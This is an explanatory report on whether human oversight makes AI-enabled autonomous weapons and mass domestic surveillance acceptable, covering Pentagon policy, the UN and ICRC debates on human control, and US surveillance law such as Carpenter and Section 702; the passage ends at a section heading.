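# Whether human oversight makes autonomous weapons and AI mass surveillance acceptable, and what the public thinks

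## Autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and the human role in each

Armed forces can use artificial intelligence to find and attack targets, and governments can use it to watch their own populations. Many governments, companies and citizens accept one or both uses as long as a human oversees them, while others reject them whatever the oversight. Several events made the question urgent in 2026. In February the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) was pressing the AI company Anthropic to drop its limits on both uses, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). In June President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its rules on autonomy in weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous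 Warfare Command at the end of September. Two months later Pentagon officials set deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). In November states meeting in Geneva again put off a decision on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

A weapon counts as autonomous because of what it does, not how it looks. The Department of Defense's standing directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Human Rights Watch (2026) uses a similar definition, in which the weapon selects its targets based on what its sensors detect rather than on human input. The person who activates the weapon gives up some control and, as the Turkish news channel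 A News explains, may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

Neither test mentions AI, and some autonomous weapons don't use it. Israel's Harpy drone could detect and destroy enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* classes it as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. The V2U, a recent loitering munition (a drone that searches an area for a target and then dives into it), does use AI. Russia deployed it in February 2025, according to Ukrainian intelligence. It can reportedly find, select and attack a target where jamming has cut all radio contact with its operators.

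Reports of this kind call for some caution because outsiders can rarely establish how much a human did in a particular attack. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia is closest, but it also says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems".

Most of the drones in the war in Ukraine are flown remotely by a pilot, who watches the picture from the drone's camera and steers it into the target. CSIS counts three to six people behind one such strike, including the pilot, an operator who watches the sensor and electronic-warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides to attack. Drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties, according to an estimate in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand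 AI and drone capabilities*. But remotely flown drones depend on a continuous radio link, and most of them crash or drift off course if the enemy jams it. Much of the military interest in autonomy comes from this weakness. A drone that can finish its mission without the link is harder to stop and may need fewer people.

Semi-autonomous weapons fall between the two. They attack only targets that a human has selected, though they may guide themselves to those targets. In earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, for example, a human operator did most of the flying and chose the target, and the munition could then pursue it even after losing its data connection.

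Under the Pentagon's directive, an operator may select a single target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as every tank of a given model. In Operation Spiderweb, a Ukrainian attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the final target groups on their screens. Each drone could then correct its course without a signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Just Security describes a harder, hypothetical case. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, the directive does not make clear whether they are still attacking what a human selected.

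The hardware does not always show which category a weapon belongs to. The Turkish manufacturer STM says a human operator carries out its Kargu-2 drone's strike missions from start to finish. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there, which STM disputes.

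Targeting software does not launch weapons itself. According to Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*, the Israeli military's Lavender and Gospel systems reportedly use AI to generate very long lists of targets, which a human operator must approve before any strike. Under the usual definition, they are not autonomous weapons. This does little to reassure Peter Asaro, co-founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, because the choice of targets is still largely automated and it is unclear how much the human checks.

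The CSIS paper wants the United States to adopt autonomy faster, but it too argues against focusing on the munition, because the decision to strike is increasingly made in the software that combines sensor feeds and assigns targets. It proposes that any software able to select and attack targets without further human action should itself count as an autonomous weapon. Even that wider definition would exclude Lavender and Gospel, because a human approves the list of targets.

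### Mass domestic surveillance

Mass domestic surveillance is the collection or analysis of data on a country's own population at large, without requiring suspicion of each person. A wiretap on one suspect does not qualify because it targets a single person. Bulk interception of foreign communications may be mass surveillance, but its aim, at least, is not domestic.

Bulk collection predates today's AI. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US government was collecting telephone metadata in bulk, including who called whom, when and for how long. The government argued that these records did not carry the same privacy protection as the contents of a call. Scientific American points out that this argument concerned human analysts searching the records. Relying on human analysts limits surveillance whatever the law permits, because an agency can store billions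 of records but may have enough staff to read only a few of them.

AI takes that limit away. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive writes that under current US law the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant (Amodei, 2026). Each record on its own may be innocuous. Suppose one file shows that a phone spends every night at the same address and every Tuesday afternoon at a clinic, a second shows what someone at that address reads online, and a third shows whom they meet. Together, the files can reveal the person's name, illness and circle of friends. An investigator could make these connections by hand for one person, but software can make them for everyone in the files without the government collecting any new records, so the definition has to cover analysis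 as well as collection.

The limits of mass surveillance are harder to define than those of autonomous weapons. Asaro holds that, by a simple definition, any mass collection of data that someone asks an AI to examine is mass surveillance. That would include a great deal of routine government work. The Pentagon's side has complained of a large gray area. Asaro says this may be because mass surveillance really is hard to define, or because officials want to do it and would rather not say so. The legal wording doesn't help much. President Trump's memorandum forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" and requires respect for the Constitution and privacy law, which would seem to allow a purchase of records that no law prohibits.

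### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate the human role in autonomous weapons and mass surveillance borrow the engineering idea of a loop that runs from detecting something to acting on it. A human in the loop approves each action. A human on the loop watches the system act and can stop it. If humans are out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

The Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the American company Anduril, can illustrate all three arrangements. They can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as a group under a single operator. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop, meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises and steps in if something goes wrong. But according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, cited by Just Security, the operator must make the final decision on whether to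 attack each target the drone has found, which puts the human in the loop. If a commander dropped that requirement and sent the same drone beyond radio range, the human would be out of the loop.

The loop terms match the Pentagon's categories only roughly. The Pentagon's directive still counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous, because it can attack without further input, and calls it an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". The uses it lists include intercepting missiles or other objects that arrive too fast, or in too great a number, for a crew to approve each shot. A ban on every autonomous weapon under this definition would therefore cover some machines that defend ships. Anthropic objects more narrowly to what Amodei calls "fully autonomous weapons", meaning those that take humans out of the loop entirely.

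In surveillance, the US Department of Homeland Security's AI directive keeps a human in the loop. It forbids officials to rely solely on AI output for an arrest, a search, a seizure, a civil penalty or a denial of benefits, so a person has to make the decision. However, MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that a September 2026 revision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including its bans on certain uses, where other law and policy allow it. A human would be on the loop if software added names to a watchlist by itself while an analyst monitored the list and could remove names. The human would be out of the loop if airport gates then turned those people away before anyone had checked.

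The example also shows that human approval comes at a different stage in each use. A person approves a weapon's attack before it happens, and the attack is the harm most people have in mind. In surveillance, a person usually approves the arrest, after the software has already read everybody else's records. People disagree about whether that reading is itself a harm.

### The rules for attacks in war

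States have not agreed on a treaty specific to autonomous weapons, but humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to them as it does to other weapons. Three of its rules are most relevant to these weapons.

- Distinction requires those who attack to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former.
- Proportionality forbids an attack when the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate.
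- Precautions are the feasible steps that they must take, before and during an attack, to spare civilians.

Applying the rules takes different kinds of judgment. Telling a tank from a bus is a recognition task that a sensor may do well. Whether destroying the tank justifies the probable deaths on the bus beside it depends on the tank's military value at that moment, which the sensor's image does not show. According to A News, the International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to predict and limit, which makes complying with the rules harder. Governments disagree on whether the existing rules are enough.

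Constitutions, privacy statutes and courts limit how a state may watch its own people in peacetime, and these limits differ from country to country. None of the three rules applies to this surveillance.

### Four positions

People who accept all of these definitions still disagree about what to permit. On the most permissive view, any lawful use is acceptable. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a policy the Pentagon adopted in January 2026, which requires suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. President Trump's June memorandum goes further and bars companies from keeping the ability to block or disable an AI system on which American forces depend. People who hold this view can also support oversight. The same memorandum requires AI systems that people can monitor and correct, and it keeps commanders accountable. Supporters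 of this view reject limits stricter than the law, especially those set by suppliers.

Others accept these uses if humans oversee them. Governments often take this position on weapons, though they word it differently. The Cove, an Australian Army website, lists the British standard of "appropriate human oversight", the NATO principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a September 2025 joint statement in which 42 states, not including Australia, called for "meaningful human control". The Homeland Security rule on arrests and searches applies the same idea to surveillance.

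A third group would wait until the technology is reliable. Amodei takes this position on fully autonomous weapons. He accepts that they may prove critical to national defence, but argues that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them and that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. If both problems were solved, he would have no stated reason left to object.

The last position is that some uses are never acceptable, however good the technology or the supervision. People who hold it seldom apply it to every autonomous weapon. Stop Killer Robots, the main international campaign coalition on the subject, wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest. On those other weapons, the coalition is closer to people who accept autonomy under oversight.

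The same person can also answer differently for weapons and for surveillance. Amodei would wait for fully autonomous weapons to be reliable before supplying them, but he calls AI-driven mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, whether or not the AI makes errors. These positions are consistent because better AI would make a weapon less likely to hit the wrong person, but would make surveillance reveal more about each citizen's life. Someone could just as consistently believe that a machine should never take a human life and still accept large-scale analysis of personal data if a court supervises it.

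## What counts as human oversight of a weapon

A weapon that needs a person's approval for every strike is semi-autonomous, because it attacks only targets that a human has selected. Human oversight of an autonomous weapon must therefore mean something other than approving every strike. Otherwise, the claim that autonomous weapons are acceptable under human oversight would not permit any autonomous weapons.

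Anyone who defends the claim must therefore mean a weaker kind of oversight. An operator might watch the weapon and be able to stop it. A commander might decide before launch what it may attack, where and for how long, and then lose contact with it. Officials might only test and approve the type of weapon, years before anyone fires one. The main definitions differ over how much oversight they require and whether some targets should be off limits however good the oversight is.

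### The Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment"

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people in charge of them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard dates from the original version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and the Pentagon kept it in the 2023 revision, which an official quoted in a Department of Defense article called "a clarification, not a major change". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) pointed out that the phrase has been a centrepiece of the American position in UN talks, so other countries would have noticed a change in wording.

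The directive does not define "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the term ambiguous. "Judgment over the use of force" is also broader than judgment about each target. A commander who sends a weapon to search a valley has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if the weapon then selects its own target. The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without one.

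Some of the Department of Defense directive's requirements are more concrete. A weapon must complete its attacks within a time and an area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Testers must check how the weapon performs against realistic enemy countermeasures. However, the directive sets no maximum time or area, and it aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" rather than to the lowest possible level.

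Much of the oversight happens before anyone uses the weapon. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to anyone who is not a target. The weapon needs a second approval before the armed forces field it, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. By then the officials expect results from realistic tests and a full legal review. The weapon needs both approvals again if the Pentagon later makes substantial changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or the settings where it is used.

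Several kinds of weapon do not need this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they fire only at equipment
- weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

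The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The weapon must still be designed to allow for human judgment and undergo a separate legal review, but senior officials no longer check that it meets the design requirement.

The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, and it does not bind the rest of the government. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* points out that it excludes law enforcement, border control, and the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad.

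All these provisions come from the 2023 text of the directive. A newer text may replace them, because President Trump's June memorandum set a September deadline, now past, for an update, and senators have tried to write the directive into law.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners wanted a stricter standard. In 2013, Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons and humanitarian law, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control", and many states soon took an interest in it. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) attribute that interest partly to the phrase's "constructive ambiguity", which let diplomats discuss it without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. But they still had to work out what makes control meaningful.

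Article 36 (2016) proposed four elements of human control. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the weapon, the outcome sought and the context of use. Humans should judge and act in time, and be able to intervene. Someone should be accountable. The group acknowledged that the list does not settle how much control is enough. An operator may fully understand a weapon and still not know who will enter its search area an hour later.

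Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American defence analysts, offered a less demanding account in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security. Starting from the control people have over existing weapons, they argued that operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to judge whether the attack is lawful. Proper design, testing and training must also give them effective control. Operators don't have to be able to call the weapon back after launch, just as an artillery crew can't call back a shell. This makes the account easier to reconcile with the Pentagon's standard, as one would expect, since Scharre had led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive.

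In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for human control of a machine, "tracking" and "tracing". Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if an ambulance parks beside the target and this is a reason not to fire, the weapon must not fire. Tracing requires that at least one person involved in the weapon's design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what happens.

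Neither condition requires a human to pull the trigger, and pulling it is not enough to satisfy them. For example, an operator might approve targets from a list without knowing how the software chose them. The operator is in the loop, but the strikes may not respond to the reasons the operator would care about, and the operator may not understand the system well enough to be responsible for the strikes.

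Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) describes campaigners' proposed treaty, which would ban autonomous weapons that target people or lack meaningful human control, and require such control over all others. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that people can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon only if they meaningfully control it.

In 2016, Article 36 had also suggested the simpler approach of defining lethal autonomous weapons as those that lack the necessary human control. Under that definition, "an autonomous weapon under meaningful human control" would be a contradiction, and the dispute would be about which weapons qualify. The Pentagon and the UN negotiators define the weapons by what they do, so their definitions leave open whether an autonomous weapon is under meaningful human control.

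### The Red Cross's limits

The delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the UN talks in September 2026 that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. The statement appears in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech-recognition software, so the wording may be slightly off.

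Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed several kinds of limit, most of which a commander can apply before launch:

- **Target type.** The weapon may attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars.
- **Area, duration and scale.** The commander restricts where the weapon searches, for how long and how much it may attack.
- **Situation.** The commander uses it only in certain settings, for instance where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
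- **Supervision.** People can watch the weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time.

The reasoning is that no one can predict exactly what an autonomous weapon will strike, so its users must limit what could go wrong. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, likewise recommends controls on the weapon and its environment to compensate for unpredictability.

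The limit on targets also addresses the risk that a lawful target will stop being one after a weapon is launched. Many objects are lawful targets only because of how an army is using them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying civilians. A weapon that a commander launched while the bus was carrying soldiers might reach it when it is carrying civilians again. A warship is much less likely to switch to civilian use.

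The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, rather than limiting their use. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", in the style of the treaties on mines. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians, or to soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering.

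The ICRC has not proposed a maximum number of square kilometres or hours. This leaves commanders much discretion, though a single number would make little sense for both empty sea and a city.

### The UN text and its change of words

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. In December 2025 the group's draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to ensure that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. A weapon would still count as autonomous if an operator had set the parameters of its targets. States were to exercise judgement and control through measures that included these:

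- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
- The people responsible can anticipate and control the effects, for example by limiting target types, duration, area and the number of attacks.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention.
- People can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy or disable itself.
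- It stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

Article 36 approved of this method, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It called both this phrase and its own "meaningful human control" an "overarching shorthand" that needs specific rules to give it substance. Article 36 (2025) had faulted an earlier version for not clearly requiring users to adequately understand the weapon and its likely effects. The December draft addressed this understanding, but only as something states "should" ensure through testing and training.

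At the group's last session, which ended on 4 September 2026, the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment", so that "human" no longer modified "control". Israel welcomed the change because it thought the old phrase could easily be read as requiring ongoing human control while the weapon operates. In Israel's view, humans can also exercise judgment through a weapon's design, its operating limits and the decision to activate it. Britain also supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the control an armed force needs, and that the essential thing is for humans to make the judgments the law requires.

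Pakistan objected that "control" on its own might allow a machine to control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) had the same concern and asked states to attach "human" to both words. Norway said the original phrase was already a major concession. Norway and Greece could still accept the new order if the rest of the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

The more substantial disagreement was about what people must be able to do after launch. Ireland proposed that they should be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where a threat may arrive within seconds. Norway disagreed, saying that people need not control the weapon all the time, but must be able to apply a new judgment to it when the law requires one because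 circumstances have changed.

As Pakistan put it, care is a standard of conduct, while capacity is an ability to act. If the rule requires only care, a commander who makes a diligent decision before launch has met it, even if no one can stop the weapon when a school bus enters the area. If it requires capacity, the commander must either be able to stop the attack or choose an area where stopping it is very unlikely to be necessary.

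Delegations also disagreed about the list of measures. Israel and Canada did not regard it as a set of obligations to be met every time. The ICRC insisted that every measure is necessary, although the details will vary between attacks.

On the last day, Türkiye put its own interpretation on record. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate says that references to "control and human judgment" do not establish new legal standards beyond existing humanitarian law or require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. The phrase could still impose obligations. The ICRC also denied that human control over effects is a new rule, but it took this to mean that armed forces are already bound to exercise such control. Türkiye and the ICRC agree that the standard is old but may disagree about how much it requires. Russia went further the following week. It accepted that human control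 is important but wanted each state to choose its forms and methods, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

The group did not immediately release the adopted report, according to Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»* (2026), so the first accounts came from people involved in the talks. The chair told the preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) confirms that the report kept a requirement for human control and judgment, but says that negotiators removed other elements, including references to ethical considerations and to predictability, reliability, explainability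 and traceability.

The loss of predictability and reliability is probably more serious than the change in word order, because a commander can hardly limit the effects of a weapon whose behaviour no one can predict. The chair's summary mentions a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects, which partly covers predictability and reliability. In November states gave the group two more years to develop an instrument but no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

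### A loitering munition over a 10 km square

Suppose a commander believes that the enemy has air-defence radars somewhere in an area of 10 km by 10 km. An operator launches a loitering munition that will search the area for up to two hours and dive into the first military radar it detects. If it finds none, it disables itself. The operator can call off the attack while the radio link works, but does not approve the target. A second version differs only in that the munition searches for people who appear to be enemy fighters.

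| Standard | Searching for radars | Searching for people |
|---|---|---|
| A human approves each attack | Fails | Fails |
| Pentagon directive | Can pass, after senior review | Can pass, after senior review |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Passes if the operator knows enough to judge the attack lawful | Possible in principle, but much harder |
| Tracking and tracing | Passes only if the commander's choice of area makes up for what the sensor misses | Probably fails on tracking |
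| Campaigners' treaty | Passes if control is meaningful | Banned |
| ICRC | Passes if the area, duration and setting keep the effects predictable | Banned |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Passes if states apply the measures | Conflicts with the limit to military objects |
| UN report, September 2026 | Passes if its use complies with the law | No outright ban, but must comply with the law |

Both versions are autonomous under the Pentagon's directive because the operator has chosen a type of target, not a particular one. Neither qualifies for an exemption, because the munition is used to attack, not to defend a base or vehicle. If the Pentagon approved the radar version, using the same munition against people would normally require two new approvals. The reviewers might well refuse because of the risk to bystanders, but the directive does not require them to.

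For the radar version, most of the other standards depend on what is in the square. The sensor may recognise a military radar very reliably and still fail to detect a family sheltering beside it. In an empty desert this matters little, and the commander can reasonably anticipate the effects for two hours. If the square contains a town, the commander may need to shorten the search, reduce the area or keep someone watching. A jammed radio link would leave no one able to intervene. This is a problem under Article 36's elements but might not be under the December draft, because a munition that disables itself satisfies the draft's measure on deactivation.

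Tighter limits solve fewer of the problems with the version of the munition that searches for people. Using it in a small, unpopulated area reduces the danger to civilians, but a soldier there can still be wounded or surrender. The munition would have to detect this from the air and call off the attack, or the operator would have to see it in time. This is why the ICRC treats a ban on targeting people as separate from its limits on area and duration.

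The December draft nearly excluded this version by saying that states "should" limit the weapons to military objects, but it did not require them to. By the summer of 2026 the negotiators had removed the restriction on targets, and the ICRC asked them to restore it in a stronger form. Neither the chair's summary of the final report nor Human Rights Watch's account mentions the restriction being restored.

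The classification could change again if scouts found a particular enemy platoon and the operator sent the munition after it. The Pentagon would call a weapon intended only for attacks of this kind semi-autonomous and exempt it from senior review, even though its targets are people. The chair of the UN group also distinguished between a formation that personnel have identified and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. But he added that the UN definition depends on what a weapon can do, not on what it was designed to do. A munition that could search the whole square for anyone who looked like a fighter would therefore still seem to be autonomous under that definition, even when a human had chosen the platoon.

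## What counts as human oversight of surveillance

A commander oversees an autonomous weapon mainly by deciding when to launch it and within what limits. Surveillance has no single moment like this. An agency gathers records, stores them, searches them and acts on what it finds, sometimes years later. People can intervene at four points along the way:

- **Before collection.** A judge decides whether the government may obtain someone's records at all, usually by granting or refusing a warrant.
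- **At the search.** Rules limit who may look through stored data, whom they may look for, and why.
- **After a flag.** Software picks out a person, and an analyst or officer checks the result before anyone acts on it.
- **Afterwards.** Auditors, courts and legislators examine what the agency did, and can punish staff or change the rules.

All four count as human oversight, but they protect people from different things. A warrant requirement can stop the government from getting a person's records. Having a person review the case after software flags someone can prevent a wrongful arrest, but by then the software has already searched everyone's records.

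Research on overseeing AI mostly concerns the later points. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity in which people monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law requires it. This definition fits an analyst who checks flags, or an auditor who looks for patterns of error over several months. It is a weaker fit for a judge who refuses a warrant, because the judge stops the system from getting the data. Gaube, Langer and colleagues also warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so.

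### The warrant and Carpenter v. United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people from unreasonable searches. It allows judges to issue a warrant only on probable cause, which roughly means a reasonable basis for believing the search will find evidence of a crime. The warrant must also describe the particular place to search and what to seize, so it can't authorise a search of everybody.

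For decades, the Supreme Court held that people generally lost this protection for information they had given to a company, such as a bank or a telephone provider. It made an exception in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Investigators of a series of robberies had used a court order that required less than probable cause to obtain 127 days of location records for Timothy Carpenter's phone, almost 12,900 points. The justices ruled five to four that obtaining the records was a search and that the government generally needs a warrant for them. Chief Justice John Roberts compared the tracking to an ankle monitor and added that police could use such records to retrace the past movements of anyone with a phone, including people they had not suspected at the time.

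The majority called its decision narrow. It did not decide whether police need a warrant for real-time location data or for a list of every phone that connected to a particular mast. It also did not question the use of conventional security cameras or consider data collection for foreign affairs or national security. An agency that wanted to watch a whole population might well rely on some of these sources.

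### Searches under Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress enacted in 2008, relied much more on oversight after collection. It let intelligence agencies compel American communications companies to hand over the messages and calls of foreigners believed to be abroad. The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved the government's procedures for up to a year at a time, rather than each target, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains.

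This collection is not mass domestic surveillance, because agencies select each target individually and the targets are foreign. But when a target and an American exchange messages, the agencies get the American's side of the exchange too. The FBI can then search part of the database for a particular American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. Americans' privacy therefore depends heavily on the rules for these searches, which officials call queries.

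According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), anyone running a search must intend to find foreign intelligence, have specific facts that make finding it reasonably likely, and design the search to avoid retrieving unnecessary information. The FBI can search only messages collected from targets relevant to its full national security investigations, about 3% of all targets. Staff of the board, a federal watchdog, published the report without a vote by a quorum of its members.

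FBI personnel broke the rules for years. In April 2022 the surveillance court counted more than 278,000 improper searches, according to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, an opinion newsletter. They included searches on people arrested during the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 6 attack on the Capitol, and 19,000 donors to one congressional campaign.

The design of the software contributed to the problem. Until the summer of 2021, an FBI employee who searched several databases at once would also search the Section 702 data unless they opted out. The FBI then required employees to opt in. Searches on Americans fell from about 3.2 million in the first half of 2021 to about 223,000 in the second half, but the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board attributes almost all of the first-half searches to several large batches run by one user, who was looking for potential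 victims of a Russian cyber threat.

In 2024 Congress tightened the rules, and FBI personnel must now give a written reason for each search on an American and get approval in advance from a supervisor or FBI attorney. An FBI auditor and a Justice Department lawyer check each search afterwards. The FBI ran 119,383 of these searches in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Justice Department audits found that 98.66% of them complied with the rules in the year to April 2025. At that rate, about 100 of the searches in 2025 would have broken a rule.

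These are large improvements, and Klein (2026) cited the reforms' success in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The fall in numbers may also have a drawback. Justice Department officials suggested that paperwork, repeated audits and fear of discipline may deter staff from justified searches, and the board's staff worry that the FBI could miss threats as a result.

#### Searches that no one counted

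Auditors can check only the searches they know about. From 2014, one FBI system let analysts run a search and then filter the results to show the messages of a single participant, who might be American. The system did not treat this as a new search, so it required no reason or approval and kept no record. The Justice Department first raised the issue in August 2024 and decided in February 2025 that using the filter was a separate search. The FBI then rebuilt the tool to record each use of the filter, but no one can determine how often analysts had used it before.

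The board's staff consider the privacy risk minimal because the filter almost always showed messages that the original search had already returned. This is less reassuring if the original search was for a foreigner, because an analyst who then filters the results for one American is looking for that American, and the stricter rules should apply.

The surveillance court apparently took a similar view on 17 March 2026. IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling* cites press reports that the court objected to search filters and ordered the government to rebuild them, but still authorised another year of collection. The ruling was still secret in late October, more than a month after the legal deadline for releasing it or a summary. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless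 FISA Surveillance?* reports that FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau's searches were "over 99 percent compliant".

The compliance rate is still useful evidence about the searches the FBI recorded, but it doesn't show how many went unrecorded. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that the true number of searches may be much higher. Justice Department reviewers did eventually find the problem when they noticed the filter during a visit to an FBI field office, but the tool was ten years old by then.

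#### The dispute over a warrant

The Brennan Center wants the FBI to get a warrant, or a similar order from the surveillance court, before reading Americans' messages in the database. It argues that the FBI and Justice Department cannot police themselves. Klein opposes requiring a court order because the government has already collected the data lawfully, and considers the effect on privacy modest. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law argues that the Fourth Amendment does not always require a warrant for a foreign intelligence search.

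Courts have treated collecting messages and searching them differently. Three federal appeals courts have held that the government needs no warrant to incidentally collect Americans' messages. One of them, the Second Circuit, ruled in 2019 that a later search of those messages is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. Locke Step recounts that a judge in Brooklyn then found that the FBI had violated the amendment by searching for one US resident's messages without a warrant, although she did not exclude the evidence.

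A warrant requirement is more practical now that there are fewer searches. Judges would have faced up to about 119,000 applications in 2022, but at most about 7,400 in 2025. However, the proposed requirement would protect only Americans, so the government could still search for foreigners without a warrant.

Congress did not resolve the dispute before Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026. The Senate had voted 52 to 47 against taking up a House bill to renew it, and the House then voted 218 to 198 against a short extension. Many Democrats were objecting to President Trump's choice of acting intelligence director, so these votes do not clearly measure support for a warrant.

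The searches and the collection have continued because the surveillance court's March approval outlasts the law. That approval ends on 17 March 2027, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* After that, if Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. The administration asked Congress in November to restore the law, but by 18 November negotiators had not decided whether to include it in the annual defence bill. According to the Congressional Research Service, one Senate bill would renew the law with a warrant requirement, while a House bill would extend it unchanged.

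### Data the government buys

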